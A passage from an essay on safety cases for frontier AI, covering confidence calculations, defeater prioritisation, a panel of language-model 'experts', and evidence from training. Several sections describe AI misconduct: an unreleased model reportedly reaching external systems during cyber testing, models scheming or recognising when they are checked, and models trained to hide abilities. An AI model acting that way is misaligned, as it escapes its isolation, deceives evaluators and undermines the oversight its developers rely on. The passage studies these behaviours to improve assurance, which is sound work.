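
Multiplying the three confidences gives 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues also gave the sideclaim about delays a confidence of 80%, which reduces the product to 17%. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, confidence in the seven-day claim is zero because the doubts add up to more than 100%.

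In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example and concluded that the product is exactly the probability that all three claims are true, because the later claims are conditional on the earlier ones. The five days for updating the case, for instance, begin when someone detects an attack, so the 81% applies after a successful detection.

However, the seven-day claim can be true even if one of its three subclaims is false. Suppose monitoring takes two days to detect an attack, the developers need three days to update the case, and they take the system offline a day later. They miss the first deadline but finish in six days. So 21.8% is the probability that every activity meets its own deadline, and the probability that they finish within seven days may be higher.

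A real case should not have used any of the three claims in this calculation, because neither 48% nor even 81% would meet any reasonable threshold for a serious hazard.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence a better version of the argument would need. That version has seven components: three claims with evidence, a sideclaim for each, and the sideclaim about delays. For 95% confidence overall, each component needs about 99.3% under either rule. If each component had 95% confidence, multiplying them would give only 70%.

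They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about how attackers and executives will behave. The complete safety case would also have many more components, and 95% confidence might be far too low for a system that could cause a catastrophe. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they conclude that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

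If developers refuted the defeater about slow detection, and this raised the 60% in the table to 85%, overall confidence would rise from 17% to 25%. If they instead refuted the defeater about pressure on executives, and this raised the 80% to 90%, overall confidence would rise to only 20%. Refuting both would raise it to about 28%, so developers would need to do more than answer these two defeaters.

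Barrett and colleagues propose a score for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. They add the probability that a defeater is true to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divide by the effort of investigating it. Developers can also weight the three quantities differently. The objection about detection scores 1.38 and the one about executives scores 0.85. Adding the first two quantities is questionable, because a defeater that is almost certainly true but hardly matters would get a high score, and multiplying them would avoid this. Barrett and colleagues reduce the problem by telling developers to deal first with any defeater that threatens the logic of the argument.

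They also recommend presenting the results to executives in a chart that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the level of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. In their example the numerical confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. They would rather report a 10% chance of harm than a 90% chance of no harm, because the positive wording may encourage people to take risks.

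### A panel of language models

One established way to estimate the probabilities in such calculations is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers before each new round. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 instances of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini instead.

Each instance of the model was instructed to play one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst, using a setting chosen to make the model's answers more varied. The panel answered each question for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to "experts" whose answers had changed less between rounds.

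Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. People had posted the questions after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have learned the outcomes. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The researchers note that the comparison was in one way unfair to the panel, because the human forecasters could use more recent information.

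Good calibration does not show that the panel can tell which events will happen. If 40 of 100 events occur, a forecaster who gives each one a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one event from another. The panel avoided extreme probabilities more than the human forecasters did. It also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

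Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely the eight defeaters in the cyber template were to be true. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around the further training meant to reveal its abilities. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates for each defeater had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. They saw this consistency as an advantage over human experts, who often disagree.

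Consistency is much less valuable here than it would be among people who had formed their views separately. All 50 "experts" were the same model with different instructions, so they probably shared many of its mistakes. Members of a human panel can also share assumptions, but they have at least had different training and experience. The weighting may make the problem worse, because an expert can repeat a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

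The forecasting questions were also easier to judge than the defeaters. A Metaculus question has a date and an agreed way to decide the answer, while one of the paper's defeaters, "cyber risks may outpace monitoring", has neither. A confidence of 71% in that statement is hard to interpret, since almost anyone would agree that cyber risks *may* do this. The estimates for seven of the eight defeaters are so close together that they are of little use to developers deciding which to investigate first.

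Newer models may well forecast better than GPT-4o-mini, but they would still need a clear question. Barrett and colleagues call their results preliminary and expect human experts to remain on such panels for now, alone or with help from language models.

### When a model has the ability

Barrett and colleagues wrote about models that Anthropic placed at level 2 on its safety scale. These models showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were not yet reliable enough to be useful for causing harm. The researchers thought an inability argument might be adequate for such models and expected more capable ones to need other arguments.

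Developers can no longer claim that the leading models are unable to help with serious cyberattacks, although the claim may still be true of weaker models. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that OpenAI was already assuming in December 2025 that new models could pose a "high" risk. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, which is above "high". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported strong cyber capabilities that year.

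An inability argument for one of the leading models could still be valid, but its central premise would be false. The model's developers would instead need a control or trustworthiness argument, with evidence that the safeguards work or that the model reliably refuses to help attackers. The seven-day argument would still be relevant, because it is about how quickly developers respond and does not assume the model is harmless. It would not work for a model that anyone can download. As Goemans and colleagues note, developers cannot effectively take such a model offline, because other people can copy and redistribute it.

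OpenAI accepted a cautious assumption about its new models, like the engineer who assumed that every elevator passenger weighs 100 kilograms. If the assumption is wrong, the developers may spend money on unnecessary safeguards, whereas wrongly assuming that a model is harmless could lead to a serious attack. If the second mistake is 99 times as bad as the first, developers should be at least 99% confident that a model is harmless before treating it that way. In the calculation above, a low test score left the assessor only 83% confident that the model was harmless.

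Developers who cautiously assume that a model is dangerous still need evidence that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI planned to reduce the risk with several layers of protection, including training its models to respond safely to harmful requests. Assessors would have to ask whether the layers could all fail for the same reason.

Some safeguards failed during testing in 2026, when test environments that developers had believed were isolated turned out not to be. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls on research systems and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

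The claim that the test environment is isolated is easy to accept without much evidence, because it describes the developers' own equipment. If the claim is false, outsiders may be harmed before the model is released. The test results may also mislead assessors, because a model with access to outside systems may succeed or fail for reasons the evaluators did not intend.

### Evidence from before release

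The incident supports the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that many safety cases for frontier AI consider only deployment. A safety case that begins with the decision to release a model leaves out accidents during training and testing.

Feakins and colleagues also think tests at release are the wrong foundation for a safety argument. They compare frontier AI with aerospace, where engineers test how equipment withstands collisions with birds, but only as one part of a longer argument. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues similarly want AI developers to record what they did during training to reduce each hazard, and why they thought it would work.

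Evidence about how developers trained a model could help make up for weak test evidence. Assessors of an airliner can start with high confidence because they know how engineers designed and checked it, so they need less evidence from tests. Evidence about a model's training will probably be weaker, because developers do not design a language model's abilities one by one, as engineers design the parts of an engine. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may reduce the chance that a model learns a dangerous skill, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot remove all of it from such large datasets. They also expect formal proof to be difficult for systems this complex.

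Barrett and colleagues criticize the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues for giving no argument that connects its evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. The template supports this claim directly with evidence of monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol. Goemans and colleagues did list two doubts about the claim: harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues wrote out the missing steps, so they could attach similar doubts to the specific deadlines for detection and shutdown.

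Feakins and colleagues offer their own example, whose top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazards. One is that the model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each hazard, they cite measures during development, at deployment and afterwards. The example is only illustrative, and a real case would need a sideclaim that no other hazard could be catastrophic. The example's evidence comes from published research, not from tests of a particular model, so it shows where evidence belongs in the argument but not how to decide whether there is enough.

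OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, found that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues describe this as an implicit argument that the developers have reduced the risk, and suggest that the developers might accept what remains as residual risk.

Scheming became much rarer in the tests, but the safety case has to show that it will be rare when people use the model. An assessor should ask whether the training made the model less inclined to scheme or better at recognizing when it was being checked, since either could produce the same fall in the test results. Even if scheming is rare in use, a rate of 1% could be far too high for a model that performs millions of tasks, so the developers would also have to show how much harm each failure could do.

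### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for evidence

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's safety practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) states that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

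Levels such as "high" and "critical" are thresholds for what a model can do. Assurance 2.0 also needs thresholds for how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts that a model is below a given level. Two developers with the same definition of "critical" could reach different decisions about the same model if one accepts a few low test scores as proof that the model can't reach that level and the other requires months of elicitation.

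Barrett and colleagues recommended creating standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI. They set no threshold for the weight of evidence and considered it a subject for further research. A good start would be for developers to report how often their tests fail to detect an ability that a model is known to have. Evaluators could measure this by testing models that have the ability, including some trained to hide it. The results would give assessors an estimate of P(E | not C), the probability they most need to judge how strongly a low score supports the claim that a model lacks the ability.
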